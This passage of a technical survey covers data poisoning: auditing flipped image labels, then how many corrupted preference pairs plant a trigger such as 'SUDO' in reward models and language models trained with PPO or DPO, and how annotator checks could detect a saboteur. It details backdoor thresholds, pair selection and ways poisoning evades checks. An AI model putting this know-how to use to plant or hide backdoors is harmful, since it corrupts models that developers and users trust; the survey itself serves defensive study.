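A common shortcut is to look for labels on which the trained model still has a high error. This works poorly because the model has already learned to predict most of the flipped labels. To catch 90% of the flips, Dey and Islam had to delete 14,382 honestly labelled images in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack. The class-average audit on DINOv2 features required deleting only 69 and 2,082, respectively.

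Frozen features can make a detector worse. On the dog-to-cat attack, they lowered activation clustering's AUROC within the cat class from 0.903 to 0.122, far worse than guessing. Activation clustering relies on a difference that the poisoned model creates when it learns the trigger. DINOv2 hasn't learned the trigger, so clustering its features produced two groups of nearly equal size that had little to do with the flips. Frozen features therefore suit detectors that compare an image with its label, but not those that look for an unusual group within a class.

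### What protection costs in deleted images

Deleting images removes honest labels as well as flipped ones, so an audit can reduce ordinary accuracy. The table gives Dey and Islam's results after retraining, averaged over three runs:

| Attack | Audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
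| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

On the trucks, the class-average audit removed the trigger and brought clean accuracy close to the 92.57% of a model trained on correct labels. At least 1,481 of the deleted images had correct labels, since only 1,500 labels had been flipped, but losing them did little harm. On the dogs, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time after the audit, compared with about 6% for a model trained on correct labels.

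The comparison probably exaggerates how many images SPECTRE needs to delete. Dey and Islam deleted 20% of every class, arguing that a defender doesn't know which class the attacker is targeting. But Hayase and colleagues' full procedure estimates the target class and deletes only from that class. If it had correctly picked deer, a 20% cut would have deleted about 1,200 images instead of 10,000. Dey and Islam acknowledge that SPECTRE is much more efficient when the target class is known. In that case, on the dog-to-cat attack, it caught 83% of the flips and deleted 1,739 honest images, while the class-average audit caught 90% and deleted 2,082.

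The class-average audit is also quicker than SPECTRE. Running all the images through DINOv2 took about 8% as long as training the model once. SPECTRE needs features from a model trained on the suspect data, so the project has to train once before the audit and again after deleting images.

### Why a better detection score can give a worse model

Choosing the audit with the highest AUROC can be a serious mistake. In the next table, every audit deleted the same number of images from the dog-to-cat dataset. Average precision measures how many of the labels near the top of the suspicion list are flipped, and guessing would give about 0.03.

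| Detector on DINOv2 features | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class averages, without dropping outliers | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Class averages, after dropping outliers | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The two detectors with the highest AUROC gave the least protection. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but an audit deletes only the few thousand ranked highest.

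For example, suppose 1,500 of 50,000 labels are flipped, and a project deletes the 2,400 most suspicious images. One detector ranks 2,425 honest labels above all the flips and the remaining honest labels below them. Each flip outranks 95% of the honest labels, so AUROC is 0.95, but the project deletes no flips. Another detector ranks 1,350 flips at the top and scatters the other 150 at random among the honest labels. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but the project deletes at least 1,350 flips.

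Average precision is a better guide because it gives most weight to the top of the list, but it isn't perfect either. Dropping outliers from the class averages improved average precision, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often. That increase may be chance, since results for the same audit varied by about 2.5 points between training runs. The gap between Confident Learning and the class-average audits, at more than 40 points, is much too large to be chance.

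Jha and colleagues found that carefully chosen flips are much more effective than random ones, which may also help explain the mismatch. Because a detection score counts all flips equally, an audit could score well by catching many weak flips while leaving the most effective ones in the data. Only retraining shows whether the remaining flips are enough to install the trigger, so a project should judge an audit by the retrained model.

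### Why deleting more images stops helping

An audit finds the obvious flips first. On the dog-to-cat attack, nearest-neighbour disagreement caught about 1,016 flips in its first 2,728 deletions. A looser threshold raised the total to 5,917 deletions and caught about 420 more flips, but removed about 2,770 more unflipped images. Many of those would be dogs that look like cats or cats that look like dogs, which the model probably needs to learn the difference.

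Catching more flips may not make the model safer. An attacker who knows which audit a project uses can choose flips that make it much less effective. Dey and Islam tested one such attack on the dogs, comparing an audit that caught 28% of the flips with one that caught 45%. After retraining, attack success was 24.2% with the first audit and 22.2% with the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three training runs. They conclude that catching more flips eventually stops improving protection.

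The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't fully establish it, because deletion lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points in these tests, which left little room for one audit to beat the other. On the easier truck-to-deer attack, deleting more images by increasing k from 200 to 500 still helped slightly. Attack success fell from 0.7% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 92.27% to 92.36%. The point where deletion stops helping therefore depends on the classes, and a project has to find it by retraining after deleting different numbers of images.

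### Counting the flips that would look ordinary

An audit is weakest where an attacker can find images whose wrong label would match their neighbours' labels. Dey and Islam's counts of passable flips, 265 for dogs relabelled as cats and zero for trucks relabelled as deer, identify these weak spots. To get the count for dogs, they calculate the score that each dog would have after the change:

disagreement after relabelling = 1 − (neighbours labelled "cat") / k

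A dog with 12 cats among its 20 neighbours would score 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, so the audit wouldn't flag it. Of the 90 possible pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, 29 had a count of zero.

Across the four pairs that Dey and Islam attacked, flips were harder to find where the count of passable flips was higher. The class-average detector's average precision was 0.976 for the pair with a count of zero, and 0.789, 0.786 and 0.727 for the pairs with counts of 72, 82 and 265. But a higher count didn't mean that more of the attack survived, so a project should treat any count above zero as a warning rather than a measure of severity. The count can also be too low, because flips that lie close together become one another's neighbours and so look ordinary.

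The calculation requires correct labels, so a project can't rely on running it on a suspect dataset. It could instead use an earlier batch that experts have checked, or a trusted sample of the current one. Extra annotators are most worth paying for on pairs with a count above zero, because the audit is least able to make up for their absence there.

### Running an audit

The evidence for this approach is narrow, because Dey and Islam used one small image dataset, four pairs of classes, one type of network and one trigger that worked reliably. Before the audit, their dataset contained 1,500 flips in every test except those where the attacker adapted to the audit. If it had contained 300, the neighbour check would still have flagged roughly 1,600 honest images on the trucks, and about one flagged image in seven would have been a flip, compared with nearly half in their test. Preference pairs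 raise different problems, which "Finding corrupted preference pairs and limiting their effect" covers.

A real project also can't measure attack success directly, because it doesn't know the trigger. It can rehearse the audit on a trusted dataset similar to its own, after someone outside the audit team has planted a known trigger in a copy. The procedure is then:

1. **Choose the features.** Use an encoder that hasn't trained on the suspect labels, and check on some trusted images that it places members of the same class close together. DINOv2 does this well for CIFAR-10, where its nearest neighbours give the right class 96.3% of the time. It may do much worse on medical scans or satellite pictures, which Dey and Islam didn't test.

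2. **Choose the statistic.** Class averages worked best in these experiments. Nearest-neighbour disagreement may be a better choice if a class contains several distinct kinds of image, such as scans from two very different machines, because a single average would describe neither kind well.

3. **Set a deletion budget.** Dey and Islam counted the images that disagreed with more than half of their neighbours, then deleted that number of images with the highest class-average scores. This doesn't require knowing how many labels are corrupted. A project could also have trusted staff relabel the flagged images instead of deleting them. On the trucks, the neighbour check flagged 2,981 images, of which about 1,370 were flips, so staff could have corrected 91% of the flips by rechecking 6% of the dataset. If most of the wrong labels came from a few annotators, their other work would need checking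 too.

4. **Retrain.** Train the model several times on the audited data, since results vary between runs. Do the same with the full dataset and with a copy from which the same number of random images are missing. The random deletions show how much of any improvement comes from choosing the right images.

5. **Compare the retrained models.** Measure clean accuracy and attack success for each one, and repeat with other statistics and budgets. Use the audit that leaves the lowest attack success at an acceptable clean accuracy, even if another has a higher AUROC, and then run it on the real dataset.

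## How many corrupted preference labels it takes to change a language model

The number of corrupted preference labels needed to plant a trigger depends partly on the training method. With PPO, the trigger has to work in the reward model and then in the language model, and the second step takes far more corrupted labels. DPO has only one step because it trains the language model directly on the preference labels. Several teams have run experiments on the same 42,537 pairs, the part of the public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the less harmful of two responses. Swapping the labels on about 200 pairs was enough to corrupt a reward model, while planting a trigger in a language model trained with PPO took about 2,100. For DPO, the number ranged from about 200 to 2,100, depending on how the attacker chose the pairs and how the researchers measured success.

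### Corrupting the reward model

Rando and Tramèr added the word "SUDO" to randomly chosen prompts, swapped the two responses, and trained reward models based on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They then measured how often each model scored the harmless response higher.

| Pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
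| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% (425) | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% (1,276) | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% (2,127) | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The task is hard, and even the clean reward model was right only 73.3% of the time. A model that reversed every one of its judgements would score 26.7%. The 212 pairs lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 42.5%, about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and 5% took it nearly all the way. Since 212 was the smallest number tested, the threshold could be lower.

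Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, gave similar results at this stage. Selecting pairs by how harmful they were, rather than at random, didn't reliably strengthen the attack. When the team poisoned the 0.5% of pairs that a clean reward model scored as most clearly harmful, accuracy fell only to 49.1%, a smaller drop than with random selection. At 3%, the same method worked better than random selection.

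### Carrying the trigger through PPO

Next, Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to tune language models with PPO and had a clean reward model score the responses to 224 test prompts. For both model sizes, the trigger made responses clearly more harmful when 5% of the pairs were poisoned, but not at 4%.

So PPO required about ten times as many corrupted pairs as the reward model did, probably because the language model rarely wrote a harmful response for PPO to reinforce. Suppose the model would initially give a harmful response to one triggered prompt in 1,000. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one pass through the data includes about 2,127 triggered prompts, so about two harmful responses would receive a high score. At 0.5% the expected number is 0.2, and the corrupted reward model would probably never get the chance to reward one. (In practice the odds shift during training, because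 each rewarded response makes similar ones more likely.)

A rate of 3% was enough with a second pass of PPO, though the effect was weaker than with 5% and one pass. It was also enough for an attack limited to a single topic, murder, which worked well on that topic but spread little to others.

These thresholds assume that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and to run PPO, as Anthropic's published procedure did. If the developer used fresh prompts for PPO, none would contain "SUDO", so the language model couldn't learn how the reward model responds to it. The attack may then fail even at poisoning rates well above 5%, although the experiment didn't test this.

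### Whether poisoned supervised data explains the 5%

In Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, the supervised stage before PPO also used the poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model had already seen about 2,127 prompts ending in "SUDO", each followed by the more harmful response. If this training raised the chance of a harmful response from one in 1,000 to one in 20, a pass of PPO would reward about 106 harmful responses instead of two.

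Rando and Tramèr say the attack also works when the supervised data is clean, but they give no figures. They showed that poisoning the supervised data alone was not enough. With 5% or 10% of it poisoned and no PPO, the trigger didn't work on unfamiliar prompts and topics.

Sanderson and colleagues tested the two stages separately, using the same preference pairs and a newer model, Llama-3 8B:

- With 5% of the reward model's pairs poisoned and clean supervised data, the trigger had no visible effect after PPO.
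- With poisoned supervised data and a clean reward model, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time before PPO and almost never afterwards.
- With both poisoned, the trigger survived.

In the supervised stage, about 22 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger work when 5% of the preference pairs were also poisoned. The team calculated its rates for this stage as shares of the 4,500 refusals in a set of 24,500 conversations, so 0.5% means about 22 examples and 2% means 90.

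The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, but the paper also attributes one set of successful PPO results to that model. Because of this inconsistency, the Llama results are better evidence.

Poisoned supervised data probably explains much of why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked at 5%. This isn't certain, because the later experiment used a different model, a different PPO set-up and an ordinary sentence as the trigger. Repeating the original experiment with clean supervised data would settle the question. Until then, the 5% is best treated as a threshold for projects that use the same annotations in both stages. The threshold is probably higher for a project with separate, trustworthy supervised data.

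Two attackers acting independently wouldn't necessarily help each other. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the supervised data and the preference pairs different triggers, neither trigger had much effect after PPO. They poisoned only 3% of the pairs in that test, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at 5%. Still, the combined attack seems to require one person with access to both datasets, or two people who have agreed on a trigger.

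### Planting a trigger through DPO

The best-known DPO threshold, 0.5%, comes from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). The team used the same 42,537 pairs and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful the responses to triggered prompts were. The table shows the average ratings for Llama 2 7B. For the "selected" columns, the team chose the pairs in which a model trained on clean data most strongly favoured the honest response.

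| Pairs poisoned | Random, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (43) | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% (212) | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% (425) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% (1,701) | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% (2,127) | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% figure holds only for selected pairs and several passes over the data. After five passes, 212 selected pairs had as much effect as 1,701 random ones, but after two passes they had almost none. The figure also depends on the model. On Mistral 7B, which the team scored with a clean reward model, the effect after five passes was 1.62 at 0.5% and 4.57 at 1%.

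Few annotators could select pairs this way, because it requires the whole dataset, its correct labels and a copy of the developer's model. A substitute model may not work. The best pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, and even Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%. A vendor that holds the finished dataset is much better placed to select pairs this way than someone who labels them one at a time.

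For random flips, Pathmanathan and colleagues put DPO's threshold at 4% to 5%, the same as PPO's. Their results therefore suggest that DPO is easier to poison than PPO only when the attacker can choose the pairs. A trigger also reduces the number of pairs the attacker needs. Without one, the team had to swap 25% of the pairs, over 10,000, to make the model harmful on all prompts, even after selecting the most effective pairs.

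Sanderson and colleagues needed fewer random flips than Pathmanathan and colleagues. On Qwen3 1.7B, with clean supervised data and a single pass, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time with 1.5% of the pairs poisoned and 100% of the time with 2% (about 851 pairs). They may have needed fewer because they updated all of the model's weights, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. The measure may also explain the difference, because Sanderson and colleagues counted even responses that only offered to help and gave no details, while a rating from 1 to 5 also reflects how harmful the response is.

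Poisoning the supervised data also lowered the DPO threshold. With 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs poisoned, attack success was 100%. When only the supervised data was poisoned, clean DPO removed the trigger completely, even with 4% of the refusals poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues add such percentages together and treat the sum as the attacker's budget, which is misleading because the two datasets differ so much in size. They describe 2% of the refusals plus 0.5% of the pairs as a larger budget that did worse, with 60.8% success. Counted in examples, it was smaller:

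| Refusals poisoned | Pairs poisoned | Total examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 447 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

Splitting the attack was therefore even more efficient than the team's percentages suggest.

Some developers use DPO first and then PPO. With this order, a clean DPO stage largely removed a trigger planted in the supervised data, and poisoning the reward model did not restore it. But a trigger planted through DPO survived PPO with a poisoned reward model. If a project can check only one set of preference pairs closely, this is a reason to choose the set used for DPO.

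### When a model learns the preference but doesn't act on it

A much higher poisoning rate doesn't guarantee success. In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reported a DPO experiment with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about artificial intelligence, and the poisoned pairs were meant to make the model express a negative view of AI. Pythia-2.8B did so on 30% of new prompts and Qwen2.5-7B on 7%, up from 1% for both. Each result comes from a single training run.

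Yet the models had learned the poisoned preferences almost perfectly. After training, Pythia assigned the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%. For Qwen, that figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

The paper suggests that this happens because DPO only compares the two responses. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the attacker's response and a ten-in-a-million chance of writing the honest one. If training cuts the chance of the honest response to one in ten million, the attacker's response becomes ten times as likely as the honest one, even though the model is no more likely to write it than before.

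Another possible explanation is that the models partly memorised the poisoned pairs without learning a general rule. The 98.7% and 99.6% come from pairs the models had trained on, while the 30% and 7% come from new prompts. Measuring the preference on new pairs would show which explanation matters more.

Hilel and colleagues also found a modest effect when they poisoned 10% of the data, or 200 of the 2,000 pairs used to train a model with DPO. The planted answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before tuning, and in 5% of open-ended responses. Their attack was meant to change answers for every user and had no trigger, which generally makes an attack harder.

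### How much the behaviour, the trigger and the model matter

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 language models at a fixed poisoning rate, nearly always training them with DPO. They tested two kinds of attack, only one of which an ordinary annotator could carry out.

In one experiment, researchers poisoned 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset by swapping preference labels so that the response that was worse on a particular quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, became the preferred one. They then measured the quality of the model's responses with an automated score. The effect varied by the quality targeted. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

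The other attack rewrote the preferred response to mention a particular name or subject, so the attacker needed to be able to edit responses. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, the results varied enormously:

- **Model.** Averaged over four names and subjects, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B.
- **Behaviour.** In Llama-2-7B, the increase was 4 points for "Tesla" and 96 points for "Trump".
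- **Trigger.** In Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points. Replacing it with "SUDO" raised them by 97 points.

Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family, so size didn't explain the differences between models. The training method mattered less than the model. On a version of the swapping attack, the average effect was 30 points with DPO and between 23 and 29 points with four alternatives.

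Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula for how often the model mentioned the name. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, with f as the frequency and r as the poisoning rate:

ln f ≈ 143r − 7.4

Under the team's formula, the frequency doubles with roughly every half percentage point of extra poison. It is about 0.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 4.5% at 3%, and almost 80% at 5%. The team calls this relationship log-linear and takes it to mean that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The formula implies something closer to the opposite, because the frequency starts extremely low and rises mostly at the higher rates.

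The formula is also not reliable enough to set a threshold. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the version for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B gives a frequency of about 6.5%, but the main experiment measured an increase of 65 percentage points. At a rate of 5%, it gives a frequency of 140%, which is impossible.

A model can learn a broader trigger than the one in the poisoned pairs, which matters to anyone who plans to search the data for a trigger. In one experiment, the team added the current year to every prompt and poisoned only those marked 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the years up to 2023 and 27 for the two poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year appeared in the training data.

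### What theory says about the minimum

Mathematical lower bounds can rule out attacks with too few flips, which experiments can't do, but only for simplified models.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives such bounds for label flips in DPO. It assumes that a fixed list of numbers describes each response and that training changes only the weight given to each number. Under that assumption, every flip shifts the direction of training by a fixed amount, never longer than 2β, where β is the same setting as in the DPO formula. This leads to a simple minimum:

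number of flips ≥ (G − ε) / (2β)

G measures how strongly training on the honest labels would pull a model away from the attacker's goal if the model had already reached it, and ε is the remaining pull that the attacker can tolerate. With β = 0.1, G = 20 and ε = 0, the attacker must flip at least 100 labels.

That minimum assumes that all the flips push in exactly the same direction. A second bound allows for the fact that they don't. An attack with K flips is impossible if:

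(G − ε)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

B is the strongest push from any single flip. The similarity μ is 1 if some pair of flips pushes along the same line and 0 if every flip pushes at right angles to all the others. In the same example, with B = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, the minimum rises from 100 flips to 312. A varied dataset is therefore harder to attack, at least in this simplified setting.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made DPO more vulnerable in practice, since it lets the model move further from its starting point. The first formula does not imply that a smaller β protects a model, because G also depends on β.

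The bounds also can't certify a real language model, because training changes how such a model represents responses as well as the weights it gives them. Exceeding the minimum number of flips also doesn't guarantee that an attack exists. One of the paper's tests on real preference data used seven flips among 50 pairs, but the researchers built the attacker's goal from those seven flips. The test therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how many flips a realistic goal would need.

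Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds new preference pairs instead of flipping existing ones. They assume the attacker knows the training process fully and can construct a pair with any desired difference between its two responses. For DPO, the number of pairs needed depends on the size of the existing dataset and on the weights of the starting model and the attacker's target model. For training with a reward model and a penalty on drift, it depends on that penalty and on the gap between the starting model and the target.

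Nika and colleagues also find that the further the target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near the starting model compared with reward-model training. This suggests that DPO is harder to poison, the opposite of what the experiments suggest. The findings don't directly conflict, because the theory concerns an attacker who wants to control all of the model's behaviour, while the experiments planted a single rule.

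### Whether the count or the share matters

According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Nika and colleagues showed that the number of added preference pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset. The right measure would then be the poisoned share of the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed in supervised fine-tuning stays nearly constant.

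The difference may come from the trigger. Every honest pair can pull against a change to the model's behaviour on all prompts, but pairs without the trigger do little to oppose a rule that depends on it. Suppose honest pairs have taught a reward model to score harmless responses h points higher, and a separate weight w favours harmful responses when the trigger appears. The k poisoned pairs push w up and a penalty of strength λ holds it down, until the two balance:

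k × σ(h − w) = λ × w

If h is 2, the harmful response gets a two-point lead when w is 4, which takes about 34λ poisoned pairs. The number of honest pairs doesn't appear in the equation, but it would if the developer averaged the training error over the whole dataset and kept the same penalty, because k would then become k/n. This is only a sketch, since real models don't keep the trigger's effect in one separate weight, but it shows why a proportional rule for general attacks needn't apply to triggers.

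None of the preference experiments settles whether the poisoning rate or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more, because they varied the rate without changing the size of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr argue that the rate matters more, because two passes of PPO at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%, even though the model saw more triggered prompts in the two passes (about 2,550 compared with 2,127). But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the reward model in the 3% run had learned from fewer poisoned pairs. The comparison provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer added clean data.

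The share is most likely to matter during PPO, if the developer runs a fixed number of updates instead of a full pass through the prompts.

Until someone runs the missing experiment, a cautious project should plan to detect a fixed number of swapped pairs, even as the dataset grows, as it would for other labels. For a dataset like Anthropic's, that number is about 200. Swapping that many pairs corrupted the reward model and, when the pairs were carefully selected, planted a trigger through DPO.

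### The results side by side

The table lists the main experiments with triggers. The counts refer to the 42,537 harmlessness pairs, and a dash marks experiments that used other data or a different selection of pairs.

| Study | Model | Method | Poisoning rate | Pairs | Outcome with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B | Reward model only | 0.5% | 212 | Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 42.5% |
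| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | PPO, supervised data also poisoned | 5% | 2,127 | Clearly more harmful responses |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | PPO, clean supervised data | 5% | 2,127 | No visible effect |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | PPO, plus about 22 supervised examples | 5% | 2,127 | Clearly more harmful responses |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | DPO, random pairs, five passes | 4% | 1,701 | Harm rating of 3.43 out of 5 |
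| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | DPO, selected pairs, five passes | 0.5% | 212 | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | DPO, clean supervised data | 2% | 851 | 100% attack success |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | DPO, plus about 22 supervised examples | 1% | 425 | 100% attack success |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models | DPO, swapped responses | 5% | – | Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points |
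| Fu and colleagues | 22 models | DPO, rewritten responses | 3% | – | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 points on average |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Pythia-2.8B | DPO, attacker-written responses | 10% | – | 30% attack success |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, attacker-written responses | 10% | – | 7% attack success |

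## What annotator checks can see in preference data

Swapping about 200 preference pairs can corrupt a reward model, so annotator checks need to detect an attack of that size. The checks used for photographs and scans rely on honest annotators usually giving the same label. But honest annotators often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and many projects collect only one label per pair, so there is no second label to compare it with.

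### How often honest annotators agree

For the public Anthropic dataset used in many of the poisoning experiments, the usual figure for annotator agreement is 63%. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Anthropic's researchers compared their choices with crowd workers' on about 320 pairs. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The calculations below use 63% for any two annotators. They are only approximate, because two crowd workers might agree more or less often than a researcher and a crowd worker.

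Other projects report somewhat higher agreement. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Experts also disagree often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

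Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

### Noticing an annotator who swaps labels

Suppose honest annotators agree on a share a of pairs, and one annotator swaps a share f of their labels at random. Some swaps turn an agreement into a disagreement, but others do the reverse, so the annotator's agreement with other people falls only to:

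b = a − f(2a − 1)

If honest agreement is 95%, swapping 10% of labels lowers it to 86%. If honest agreement is 63%, the same swaps lower it to 60.4%, which is much harder to tell from bad luck. The number of doubly labelled pairs needed to notice the drop is roughly:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly flagging an honest annotator to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching the saboteur. The table gives the formula's results for an annotator who swaps 10% of labels.

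| Labels | Honest agreement | Doubly labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.65% | 2,710 |
| Anthropic, researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 2,150 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.53% | 1,280 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 930 |
| Research reports, expert annotators | 71.4% | 710 |
| OpenAI, training contractors | 72.6% | 620 |
| A task with clear answers | 95% | 53 |

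These numbers are per annotator, and they rise steeply as the saboteur swaps a smaller share of labels. At 63% agreement, detecting an annotator who swaps 1% of labels would take about 213,000 doubly labelled pairs.

About 20 crowd workers produced roughly 80% of the data in Anthropic's project. If they shared the harmlessness pairs equally, each labelled about 1,700. Swapping 212 pairs corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, and one of these workers could have swapped that many by changing one label in eight. Anthropic would have needed second labels for about 1,380 of that worker's 1,700 pairs to have an 80% chance of noticing.

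The check is weak because it averages over all of an annotator's pairs. If an annotator reverses the preference label on every pair that contains the trigger, agreement on those pairs falls from 63% to 37%. Second labels on about 22 of them would reveal the problem, but the people running the project don't know which pairs to relabel.

Having an expert inspect the labels is of limited help. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who guess on some pairs to save effort. In their calculation, guessing on 20% of pairs looks the same as swapping the labels on 10%, since half of the guesses happen to match the honest choice. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, an inspector would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even in the best case, where the inspector knows how the whole population would divide on every pair. They point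 out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them do the labelling instead. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer checks were enough.

### Second labels, votes and adjudication

Suppose two people label each of 10,000 pairs, and one of them swaps 250 labels. With 63% honest agreement, they would have disagreed on 3,700 pairs anyway. On 63% of the swapped pairs, or about 158, the swap creates a new disagreement. On the other 92 or so, it removes an existing one, so the pair never reaches an adjudicator. The total number of disagreements becomes:

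3,700 + 157.5 − 92.5 = 3,765, or 37.65%

Chance alone typically moves this rate by about half a percentage point, so nobody would notice a rise from 37.0%. In the clinical example, where honest readers disagreed on 10% of scans, all but 25 of the 250 flips went to adjudication.

The adjudicator must also settle three times as many disputes as in the clinical example, and may be no more likely to be right than the annotators. If the adjudicator is a third person who agrees with each of the others 63% of the time, then when two such people agree, the third sides with them in (3a − 1) / 2a of cases, or 71%. The adjudicator would therefore uphold the other 29% of the 158 disputed swaps, or about 46. Together with the 92 undisputed swaps, about 139 of the 250 pairs would carry the label the saboteur wanted.

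The result is the same as in a three-person vote where one malicious annotator decides the label whenever the other two disagree. That annotator decides 37% of pairs if the other two agree 63% of the time, but only 5% if they agree 95% of the time.

Second labels still help against a trigger. The other 111 pairs keep the opposite label, so if all 250 contain the trigger, 44% of them contradict the rule the attacker is trying to teach. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, every pair with the trigger supported the rule. An attacker has the same advantage in a project that collects only one label per pair.

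A project with several labels per pair can also estimate each annotator's reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapted the Dawid-Skene method to preferences by treating "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" as the three possible labels. Like the original, their version is weak against annotators who sabotage only selected labels. It also assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, so where people's values differ, someone who consistently holds a minority view will look unreliable.

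### Asking the same person twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose avoiding the differences between people by giving each annotator some of the same pairs again. If the annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, the chance that their two labels match is:

½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

Here δ measures how inconsistent the annotator is even when careful. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches their earlier label 95% of the time, and one who guesses on 20% of pairs matches theirs 86% of the time. About 53 repeated pairs would be enough to tell the two annotators apart.

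The method depends on δ being small, which isn't always true. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When their original preference had been slight, they preferred the same response in only 17 of 29. If all ten were careful both times, 68% agreement implies a δ of 0.64, which raises the number of repeats needed from 53 to about 1,060. The sample is tiny, and the participants had an unusual task, judging how a model used its memory of them. Even so, a project should measure δ on its own task before relying on repeats.

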